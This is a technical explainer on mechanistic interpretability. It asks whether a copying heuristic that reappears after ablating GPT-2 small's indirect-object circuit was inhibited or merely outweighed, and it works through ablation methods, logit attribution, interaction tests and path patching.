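# When a heuristic returns after ablation: was it inhibited or only outweighed?

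## What it means for a heuristic to return after ablation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers in the field often use ablation, which means replacing the output of one part of the network with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see how the network's answers change.

When researchers ablate (disable) the components that a language model uses to produce the correct answer on a small task, called the task circuit, the model's answers usually just get worse. In some models, though, the answers become those of a heuristic, a simpler rule that takes little compute and is often wrong on the task, such as repeating a name from the prompt. There are two natural explanations for this. The task circuit may have been inhibiting the heuristic, or the heuristic may have been running at full strength all along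 and been outweighed, because the task circuit added more to the score of the correct answer. The founding experiments on this question mostly date from 2022 to 2024 and use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards.

### How a transformer scores the next word

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small and its successors are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers.

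At each token's position, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a representation of the token and its position, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer subtracts it.

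Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it. The match between query and keys yields attention weights, which sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream:

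head output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. Queries and keys determine the weights aᵢⱼ, which set where the head attends. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it writes. These two operations are separable, so a head that copies whatever name it attends to can stop promoting one name just because its attention has moved to another.

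MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the vector it adds.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix converts it into logits. Because everything before this point is addition, the logit of a token t is itself a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

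logit(t) = (initial vector + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs) · u(t)

where u(t) is the column of the unembedding matrix for t. The sum is exact only if one treats the scale factor of the final normalisation as a constant. In fact that factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one large contribution slightly rescales all the others.

### The indirect object identification task

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model receives an unfinished sentence:

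"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct next token is Mary, the indirect object (IO). John is the subject (S), mentioned first at S1 and again at S2. END is the last position in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The model could copy either name, but the copying heuristic outputs John because John occurs twice and more recently.

Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates, with the two names in either order. Their main measure is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. (Some later work, including the benchmark *MIB* (2025), uses the opposite sign.) Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored Mary above John 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The mean probability of the correct name was 49%, because many other continuations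 are possible.

### Three ways to ablate a component

We can write a component's output on prompt x as μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over some reference set of prompts and δ(x) is the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which removes both parts, while mean ablation sets it to μ, which removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this difference. Resample ablation inserts the output from a different prompt x′, which is μ + δ(x′), so it keeps the average but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′).

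Zero ablation replaces a head's output with an arbitrary value. Later components can depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. Perhaps for this reason, Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. Both methods remain in use, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) runs them side by side.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. Every prompt in the naming task repeats a name, so an average over such prompts would still encode that some name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removes the repetition but keeps the grammar and the expectation of a name. The choice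 of donor prompt in resample ablation matters for the same reason. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several options in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A donor with the names Alice, Bob, Alice changes who is in the sentence but keeps the pattern, while Alice, Bob, Charlie also breaks the pattern.

A replacement value can also add misleading information as it removes the original. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all three methods on one scale, on which a component's original value is +1, its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer is −1, and the midpoint is 0. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data. On the naming task, a value near −1 would favour John, not just withdraw support from Mary. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the insertion of misleading information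 "spoofing". They found that on this task, for the median component, the least harmful constant replacement caused only a third as much loss as mean ablation.

### Held down or outvoted

Wang and colleagues found this kind of reversal in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the first MLP layer, the mean logit difference changed sign. Ablating all the later MLP layers together brought it to −1.1. They left the precise role of the MLP layers to future work, and these results alone do not explain the reversal. A negative logit difference means that John now scores higher than Mary, but it does not show how strongly the model supported John before the ablation.

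A made-up example shows why. Suppose that only the copying heuristic and the task circuit affect the two names' logits.

| | Copying adds to John, intact | Task circuit adds to Mary, intact | Logit difference, intact | Copying adds to John, after ablation | Logit difference, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying outweighed | 4 | 7 | +3 | 4 | −4 |
| Copying inhibited | 1 | 4 | +3 | 4 | −4 |

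The two rows match in logit difference both before and after ablation. Gradually weakening the task circuit does not distinguish them either, because removing a fraction f of the circuit gives 3 − 7f in both rows if the inhibition lifts in proportion. John's logit would distinguish them here, since it stays at 4 in one row and rises from 1 to 4 in the other. In a real model it is only a clue, because many components write to that logit and some subtract from it. Formal criteria must therefore specify whether the inhibition acts before or after copying writes its output.

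The models in these two cases give the same answers but work quite differently. If copying is outweighed, the intact model computes the wrong answer at full strength on every prompt, but the right answer scores higher. Deleting the copying components would raise Mary's lead from 3 to 7. If copying is inhibited, the same deletion would raise it only to 4, because those components were already contributing little.

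The difference also matters when monitoring a model's internal activations. An outweighed heuristic gives a high reading even when the model answers correctly, so the reading detects the heuristic but predicts errors poorly. An inhibited heuristic gives a low reading in normal operation, so a researcher who checked only the intact model could wrongly conclude that it had no copying heuristic worth worrying about.

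Inhibition and outweighing also differ in how easily the heuristic can return. Under inhibition, the component that inhibits copying can be different from the one that supports Mary. Removing only the inhibition would raise copying from 1 to 4 and eliminate Mary's lead, even with her own support unchanged. Under outweighing, nothing inhibits copying, so John can win only if Mary's support shrinks or copying itself grows.

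This kind of release can happen without a researcher's intervention. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the intact GPT-2 small chose the repeated name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. They examined 137 errors that a fuller version of the model reproduced but a reduced version, which kept the heads Wang and colleagues had identified and mean-ablated the rest, did not. Some of the reduced model's heads normally steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. When Zhang and colleagues changed only that steering signal to match the fuller version, the reduced model picked the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. An ordinary word in the sentence could be enough to change the answer. In the fuller version, replacing the information drawn from the object word (say, "bone") with that from "snack" restored the correct name on 107 prompts. Because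 of how the 137 errors were selected, these proportions do not carry over to all of the model's mistakes.

### Telling a returned heuristic from plain damage

Ablation can also break a model, and a broken model may score John above Mary on many prompts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives useful examples of inability in tiny models trained on a six-name version of the task. A model with no attention layer gave each name a probability of about 16.7%. A model with one attention head put about half its probability on each of the two names in the prompt and could not choose between them. A model with two heads did the task perfectly. One of its heads mainly raised both names and the other mainly wrote the difference between them, so on this description losing that difference would leave a tie. A return of copying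 requires a consistent preference for John, so neither guessing among all the names nor a tie between two counts as one.

A smaller logit difference is therefore weak evidence, because general damage tends to flatten the model's predictions, and that alone would pull a difference of 3.56 towards zero. There is no obvious reason why such damage would pull the average well below zero across many names and both name orders.

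Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the answers' logits separately, since their difference can change because one rose or because the other fell. If both names' logits fall by the same amount, the difference stays the same, although the model may now give both names a low probability. A single logit must be compared with another, such as an unrelated name's, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) uses a "three-name margin", which is the correct name's logit minus the larger of the repeated name's logit and that of a name absent from the prompt. To test for a suspected return of copying, one could instead take John's logit minus the larger of the other two.

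The stricter measure can change the conclusion. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of heads that favoured the repeated name in four partly trained models. The ordinary logit difference improved clearly in all four, but the 95% interval for the three-name margin lay wholly above zero in only two. A model can also favour one name over another yet seldom produce it. One of these models ranked the correct name above the repeated one on 31.7% of prompts, well below chance, but the repeated name had a mean probability of 2.4% and an average rank of about 15 in the vocabulary.

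Generated text is another check. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes experiments that suppressed the internal features behind one answer and tried to steer the model to a different one. In 36% to 66% of cases, depending on the subject area, the model gave neither answer and produced generic or incoherent text instead.

Finally, a researcher can ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports this control for the open model OLMo 1B on a sequence-continuation task. Ablating the five heads that looked most relevant cut accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but ablating random heads from the same layer cut it by 40.7. All five were in the first layer, which processes the input for all later layers. For the naming task, the corresponding check is whether ablating random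 heads also turns the logit difference negative.

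## Four mechanisms that produce the same return

Suppose a researcher ablates the task circuit, finds that John now scores above Mary, and rules out general damage. Mary's logit may have fallen, John's may have risen, or both. To find out which, the researcher needs to measure how much each component adds to each name's logit, with and without the task circuit.

### Direct logit attribution

The usual tool for this is direct logit attribution. It starts from r, the residual stream at END after the last layer. The vector r is a sum with one term per component, r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

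GPT-2 then applies LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Only the division is hard to handle. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, one can fold the other steps into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves a vector w(t) and a constant b(t) for each token t:

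logit(t) = (r · w(t)) / σ + b(t)

If we freeze σ at its value in this run, the logit splits into one term per component:

logit(t) = b(t) + Σᵢ (rᵢ · w(t)) / σ

The term (rᵢ · w(t)) / σ is the direct logit attribution of component i to token t, or its direct write for short. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that it equals the direct effect in causal inference, which is the component's effect on the output when no later component reacts to it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network.

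The split is exact for the run that supplied σ, so researchers can test their code by checking that the terms add up to the model's score. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for models that see a few sentences with made-up labels and must then label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the sum differed from the model's score by 0.045 on average. On prompts with twelve examples, the correct label led by 0.68. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 of this lead and those in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, while the late MLP layers reduced it by 0.11.

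Direct writes are a less reliable guide to what would happen without a component, because σ would change too. Baroni and colleagues subtracted each head's output from r in GPT-2 small and recomputed the normalisation. Attribution differed from the recomputed effect by 49% of its average size (95% interval 30% to 66%). The error disappeared in a version they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. They scored single logits, and the error may be smaller for the difference between two names, since rescaling moves both. Comparisons of intact and ablated runs should still use the same σ for both, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) does. Otherwise the copying heuristic's measured write changes even when its output vector stays the same.

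Attribution also credits whichever component writes last. Gao and Gao identified twenty heads that read the labels of matching examples. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt in which one example's sentence belonged to the other class, they reproduced 1.08 of the 1.80 difference between the two prompts. When they also held the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, only 0.39 remained. About two thirds of these heads' effect had therefore passed through later components, which would get the credit in a table of direct writes. If copying also works through later components, they have to count as part of copying.

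The direct write of a whole layer can also hide cancellation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits direct writes into smaller features. In one of its examples, the final layer added only 0.7 to a lead of 4.31, because features related to verifying and checking added 3.5 and other features cancelled most of it. So a layer with no net effect on John could contain both copying and something that opposes it.

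### Why the two names need separate readings

Component i contributes rᵢ · (w(Mary) − w(John)) / σ to the logit difference. A contribution of +2 can mean that the component adds 2 to Mary's logit, subtracts 2 from John's, or adds 5 to Mary's and 3 to John's. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the component's effect on each logit separately.

Each of those logits also needs comparing with an unrelated name's, as a made-up example shows. Alice does not occur in the prompt.

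| | Mary | John | Alice | Mary − John | John − Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 15 | 13 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| Task circuit ablated | 12 | 15 | 10 | −3 | 5 |

John's and Alice's raw logits both rise by 2, so John's lead over Alice stays at 5. Without that comparison, John's rise would look like released inhibition. Mary's lead over Alice falls from 7 to 2, which accounts for the whole reversal.

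McGrath and colleagues deal with this by centring the logits, which means subtracting the average over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

centred logit(t) = logit(t) − (1/V) Σᵥ logit(v)

Rushing and Nanda do the same. One can centre direct writes too, by subtracting the average of all the vectors w(v) from w(t). *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) weights the average by the intact model's probabilities, so likely tokens count for more.

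Centred logits can give a different answer from a comparison with an unrelated name. Suppose the task circuit lowers the logit of every first name by 2 and leaves other words unchanged. Ablating the circuit then raises John's logit by almost 2 relative to the vocabulary average, but not at all relative to that of Alice, an unrelated name. The circuit did inhibit John, but no more than any other name. For a heuristic that chooses which name to copy, the better comparison is with an unrelated name, or preferably the average of several. Centred logits are more useful for testing whether the model has become more likely to produce a name at all.

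### A worked example

Let C be the task circuit and H the copying heuristic, and suppose we can set the output of either to zero. Nothing else affects the logits of the two names, and we measure all logits relative to an unrelated name at zero.

Under outweighing, H adds 3 to John whether or not C is present. C adds 5 to Mary, so Mary wins by 2.

Under upstream inhibition, C reduces H's own activation before H writes to the output. H adds 1 to John when C is present and 3 when it is absent. C adds 3 to Mary, so Mary again wins by 2 when C is present.

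Under output suppression, H always writes its full 3, but C subtracts 2 from John's logit and adds 3 to Mary's. The suppression is fixed if C subtracts the 2 even when H is inactive, and responsive if it does so only when H is active.

The next table gives the logit difference, Mary minus John, in the four runs that are possible.

| Mechanism | Both active | C ablated | H ablated | Both ablated |
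|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | 5 − 3 = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 | 0 |
| Upstream inhibition | 3 − 1 = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 0 |
| Fixed output suppression | 3 − (3 − 2) = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 − (−2) = +5 | 0 |
| Responsive output suppression | 3 − (3 − 2) = +2 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 3 − 0 = +3 | 0 |

Ablating C takes the logit difference from +2 to −3 in every row, so that change does not distinguish the mechanisms. C's direct contribution to the logit difference does not distinguish all of them either. It is 5 under outweighing and also under both kinds of output suppression, where C adds 3 to Mary's logit and subtracts 2 from John's.

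### Three measurements that separate them

Two of the measurements need only the first two runs: the change in John's logit after C's ablation, and the change in H's own direct write to John. The third is an interaction, which uses all four runs:

interaction = (both active) − (C ablated) − (H ablated) + (both ablated)

| Mechanism | Change in John's logit | Change in H's own write | Interaction |
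|---|---|---|---|
| Outweighing | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − (−3) − 5 + 0 = 0 |
| Upstream inhibition | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 2 − (−3) − 3 + 0 = +2 |
| Fixed output suppression | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − (−3) − 5 + 0 = 0 |
| Responsive output suppression | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − (−3) − 3 + 0 = +2 |

Each row is different. If John's logit does not change, C was only outweighing H. If it rises and H's write rises with it, C was inhibiting H upstream. If it rises but H's write does not change, the ablation removed some form of output suppression, and the interaction shows whether that suppression depended on H.

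The interaction measures how much C changes H's effect on the logit difference. Without C, H lowers the difference by 3, from 0 to −3. With C present, H still lowers it by 3 under outweighing, so ablating H raises it from +2 to +5. Under upstream inhibition, H lowers it by only 1, so the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2.

Upstream inhibition also shows up in the effect of ablating C, which lowers the logit difference by 5. C's direct write accounts for only 3 of that, and the other 2 come from H. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows more generally that the effect patching assigns to a component partly reflects how other components respond to it, and that in GPT-2's naming circuit this makes some components look more important than they are and others invisible. Rushing and Nanda call the case in which an ablation does more harm than the lost direct write "downstream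 breakage". Released copying would count as downstream breakage if one applied their measure to the logit difference, although H is working normally in this case.

In practice, the total effect of ablation is often smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing only its direct write, because later layers would suffer too. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it did less damage for most layers and prompts because later layers partly compensated. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, the total effects of the 45 components with the largest direct effects were only loosely correlated with those direct effects. A small gap between total and direct effects is therefore poor evidence against upstream inhibition, because compensation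 elsewhere may have cancelled the difference. Measuring H's own write is a more direct test.

### What the interaction can and cannot establish

Papers differ in the sign they give the interaction. Gong and colleagues define a component's effect as the intact score minus the ablated score, then subtract the two single effects from the joint one. For responsive suppression this gives 2 − 5 − (−1) = −2, the negative of the value above. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) applies a four-run formula to a loss, which falls as performance improves, and its sign agrees with the one used here.

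The sign of the interaction matters because backup components also produce one. Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy Mary's name in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads took over part of the work. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. That is a negative interaction in this section's convention, whereas an inhibited heuristic gives a positive one.

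An interaction's sign and size don't fully determine how two components are related. Researchers commonly read a positive interaction as synergy, meaning that two components achieve more together than separately, but C and H have a positive interaction in two rows of the table even though they push towards different names. Aghilar and colleagues prove a related limit with an output that depends on whether three random bits have an odd or even sum. When they average over any one bit, the other two have no interaction, although all three together determine the output. Similarly, a zero interaction between C and H rules out dependence only under the conditions of the test. If C inhibits H only when a third component is active, ablating that component would hide the inhibition.

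Non-zero interactions also occur outside toy examples. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports sizeable values for pairs of components in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. A positive value for a suspected heuristic therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the interaction between C and randomly chosen heads in the same layers as H.

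Computing the interaction from logits rather than probabilities is also important. Suppose Mary and John are the only candidates. The logit differences under outweighing (+2, −3, +5 and 0) then give Mary probabilities of 0.88, 0.05, 0.99 and 0.50. Applied to these probabilities, the same formula yields 0.34, even though C and H do not affect each other. This value comes entirely from the softmax, because probabilities flatten out near zero and one.

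Gong and colleagues built a search method on a similar comparison. They measure how strongly each head affects the output with a chosen set of heads present, measure it again with the set removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. Their ranking placed a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. A released heuristic should also rank high, because they measure the size of the effect and not its direction, and H's effect on the logit difference grows from 1 to 3 under upstream inhibition. The method could help find undescribed heuristics, but one would need to check which token each head favours before calling it a backup.

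The double ablation assumes that C and H are separate components. But a single name-copying head can support Mary on one prompt and John on another, depending on where it attends, and ablating it removes both. Researchers then have to target the signal that determines where the head attends, for example by path patching, which changes what one component sends to one chosen receiver.

### Shares of the reversal

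In the worked example, the logit difference falls by 5. Under outweighing, the whole drop comes from lost support for Mary. Under upstream inhibition and both forms of output suppression, 3 of the 5 (60%) come from lost support for Mary and 2 (40%) from the rise in John's logit.

Real circuits may combine several mechanisms. Let s be C's support for Mary and d the amount by which C reduces H's write. C also subtracts g from John in response to H, and f regardless of H. If H writes h when nothing inhibits it, the four runs give:

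- both active: s − (h − d) + g + f
- C ablated: −h
- H ablated: s + f
- both ablated: 0

Putting these into the formula for the interaction leaves d + g. The measurements are then:

- fall in the logit difference = s + d + g + f
- rise in John's logit = d + g + f
- rise in H's own write = d
- interaction = d + g

These are four equations in four unknowns. Suppose the logit difference falls by 5, John's logit rises by 1.5, H's write rises by 0.5 and the interaction is 1. Then s = 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, d = 0.5, g = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and f = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Lost support accounts for 70% of the fall, and upstream inhibition, responsive suppression and fixed suppression each account for 10%. The estimates of g and f are differences between noisy measurements, so they need many prompts.

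The percentages divide up the fall in logit difference, but they don't show which loss would be enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. In the 60/40 case, losing Mary's support alone would take the logit difference from +2 to −1, so John would win even if the inhibition stayed in place. Losing the inhibition alone would take it to 0, a tie. If C's support were 1.5 and H were held at 0.5 instead of 1, the intact difference would be +1, and releasing H alone would reverse the answer.

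Shares can also be negative. When Gao and Gao replaced the sentence to be labelled with one from the other class, the score changed by −1.33. Attention in the last six layers contributed −1.12 (about 84%), attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed −0.36 (about 27%), and the late MLP layers contributed +0.25 (about −19%). The remainder came from elsewhere. If C supports both names and its loss lowers John as well as Mary, the share from lost support will exceed 100%. Amounts in logits are easier to interpret in such cases.

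All of this treats C as a single unit, which requires ablating its heads together. Gao and Gao jointly ablated a group of heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B and lowered the score by 0.36, although the effects of ablating each head separately added up to only −0.01. Removing some of the heads alone had raised the score, but removing them no longer helped once the others were gone.

### Whether output suppression counts as inhibition

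Researchers use words like "inhibition" and "suppression" in a narrow and a broad sense. Wang and colleagues use the narrow sense when they call a group of heads S-Inhibition Heads, because these heads reduce other heads' attention to the subject, John. They use a separate name, Negative Name Mover Heads, for heads that write against the logit of whatever name they attend to. In the broad sense, any component that lowers a token's logit suppresses it. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several correct answers, treats every negative write as suppression. Dahiya and Blondin likewise describe a head in a fully trained Pythia model as suppressing the repeated name because its output points strongly against that name's logit.

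There is a good case for keeping "active inhibition" for the upstream kind, because output suppression is just another term in the sum. Subtracting 2 from John's logit has the same effect on the logit difference as adding 2 to Mary's. Under both output suppression and outweighing, H computes its answer at full strength, other parts of the model can still use that answer, and a monitor that reads H's activation would give the same high reading.

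However, the equivalence holds only between Mary and John, because subtracting from John's logit doesn't raise Mary's relative to any other name's. If Alice is the only other candidate, outweighing gives logits of 5, 3 and 0 for Mary, John and Alice, and Alice gets a probability of 0.6%. Output suppression gives logits of 3, 1 and 0, and Alice gets 4.2%.

There is also a case for the broad sense, at least for responsive suppression. *Copy Suppression* (2023) analyses a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses tokens the model is already predicting. Such a mechanism responds to what other components have written and counteracts it, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by inhibition. It can also protect the answer when the heuristic gets stronger. Suppose H's uninhibited write doubles from 3 to 6. Mary leads by 1 if upstream inhibition still cuts H's write to a third (3 − 2 = 1) or if responsive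 suppression still cancels two thirds of it (3 − (6 − 4) = 1). Mary loses by 1 under outweighing (5 − 6 = −1) and under fixed suppression (3 − (6 − 2) = −1).

One could test this by multiplying H's output by a modest factor, since large factors are risky. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three label-reading heads, the correct label's lead grew, but multiplying the output by eight broke the model.

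Fixed suppression fits the term "inhibition" least well, because C would subtract from John's logit even on a prompt where copying never started. It penalises the token independently of the heuristic, and it behaves like outweighing both in the interaction test and when H grows. Responsive suppression inhibits the heuristic's effect on the answer, but only upstream inhibition inhibits the heuristic itself. Grouping upstream inhibition with both kinds of output suppression is therefore reasonable when the question is whether C lowers John's logit, but not when it is whether the model is still computing the copied answer.

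Suppression counts as responsive only if copying itself strengthens it. A correlation between the two is not enough, because both could depend on the repetition of John's name without affecting each other. Rushing and Nanda's definition of erasure, in which a later component cancels an earlier one's write, likewise requires the earlier component to cause the cancellation. Ablating H while leaving the repeated name in the prompt tests whether suppression depends on copying. The suppression may shrink only partly, because a head that reacts to any prediction of John will keep responding to other components that favour him. The interaction then falls between 0 and 2.

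## Inhibition that changes where the heuristic attends

A task circuit can weaken copying by moving a copying head's attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found what is now the standard example of this upstream inhibition in GPT-2 small. Three late heads copy names to the output, and four earlier heads influence which name they copy. Researchers number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

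The copying heads are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads. At END, these heads give Mary an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether they copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Across 500 prompts, the correlation between a Name Mover's attention to a name and how much it wrote to that name's logit was above 0.81. A Name Mover that attended to John would therefore output John, so we need to explain why it usually attends to Mary.

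### Path patching step by step

Path patching measures how one component, the sender, affects a chosen input of another, the receiver. Suppose the sender is head 8.6 and the receivers are the movers' query vectors at END. The version that Wang and colleagues introduced then works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on an altered prompt with the same wording but three unrelated names, and record the outputs again.
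3. Run the original prompt with 8.6's output from the altered run. Freeze all other attention heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Record the queries that the movers would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more and replace only the movers' queries with the recorded ones. Let the model recompute everything that follows.
5. Compare the logit difference and the movers' attention with those of the original run, averaging over many pairs of prompts.

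Freezing the other heads isolates the route from head 7.9 to the movers. If a researcher ablates the whole output of 7.9, every later component receives the change, so head 8.6 might respond to it and then alter the movers itself. Step 3 prevents this by keeping 8.6 at its original output. The MLP layers are not frozen, so a "direct" effect here can pass through MLP layers but not through another attention head.

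Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when one patches whole components. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or cancels its effect. Path patching separates them because A affects the output directly only in the second.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which each add their result to the running sum:

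output = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network, so we can give each occurrence its own label:

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Setting only x₃ to the altered prompt changes what f₀ sends to f₁ but not what f₀ writes directly to the output. Setting both x₁ and x₃ to the altered prompt replaces f₀'s output everywhere, which is ordinary resample ablation.

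Wang and colleagues focused on the movers' queries because the movers' value matrices appear only to copy, and Mary's key vector comes so early in the sentence that it probably holds little information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), the S-Inhibition Heads, clearly lowered the logit difference when patched into the queries. Patching all four at once made the movers attend more to John's first occurrence and less to Mary.

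This is the clearest known case in which a heuristic's own activation changes. The patch changes only the movers' queries, so their value and output matrices stay the same, as do the vectors they read from the two names. The movers write more of John's name because they attend to it more. This change is visible in the attention weights, before anything reaches the logits. Under outweighing or output suppression, those weights would stay the same.

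### Position and token signals

The S-Inhibition Heads attend from END mainly to S2, the second John, with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues distinguish two signals that these heads pass on. The token signal identifies the repeated name, and the position signal gives the place where that name first occurred.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the four heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into the original run. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") inverts the position signal and keeps the token signal. Using random names in the same pattern keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver inverts both. Combinations of these changes give six conditions, with the following logit differences:

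| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal is enough to put John ahead, but inverting the token signal is not. A simple sum fits the six values with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

Each variable equals 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the token variable equals 0 for random names. The benchmark *MIB* still used this formula in 2025 as its reference model of the task. When both signals were inverted, the movers attended to the first occurrence of "John" and copied it.

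Wang and colleagues traced the position signal further back, to heads that attend from S2 to the first John or to the word after it. Patching these heads from prompts with an inverted position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Patching them from prompts with a different name in the same places caused less than 8% of that drop. The signal seems to depend on the distance between the two Johns rather than their absolute positions, because patching in the heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening left the logit difference at 3.57.

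These tests replaced the heads' whole outputs, so they are less specific than path patching. Later components, including the Negative Name Mover Heads, could change in response. The value of −3.16 therefore measures the four heads' total effect, and perhaps only part of that effect passes through the movers' queries.

If the steering depends on repetition, repeating Mary as well should disturb it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred John on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. In the prompts that repeated Mary, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to her second mention, although Wang and colleagues did not work out the full mechanism.

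### One-dimensional signals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked what form the signal takes in the residual stream. They measured its effect with an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention weight on Mary minus its weight on the first John. The score ranges from −1, when all attention goes to the first John, to 1, when it all goes to Mary. It averaged about 0.7 in the intact model.

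They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms:

W = Σₖ sₖ · uₖ vₖᵀ

Here W is the product of a head's value and output matrices, uₖ and vₖ are unit vectors, and sₖ is a number. Each term reads the residual stream along uₖ and writes along vₖ, so its output is a one-dimensional signal, always a multiple of vₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms.

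To find the components that head 9.9 reads, Merullo and colleagues used a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for whole heads:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

W₁ is one component of an S-Inhibition Head, W₂ is the product of 9.9's query and key matrices, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high when W₂ reads the direction that W₁ writes. The results for whole heads were mostly noise, but a few single components stood out, and component 2 of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. This search uses only the model's weights, without any prompts.

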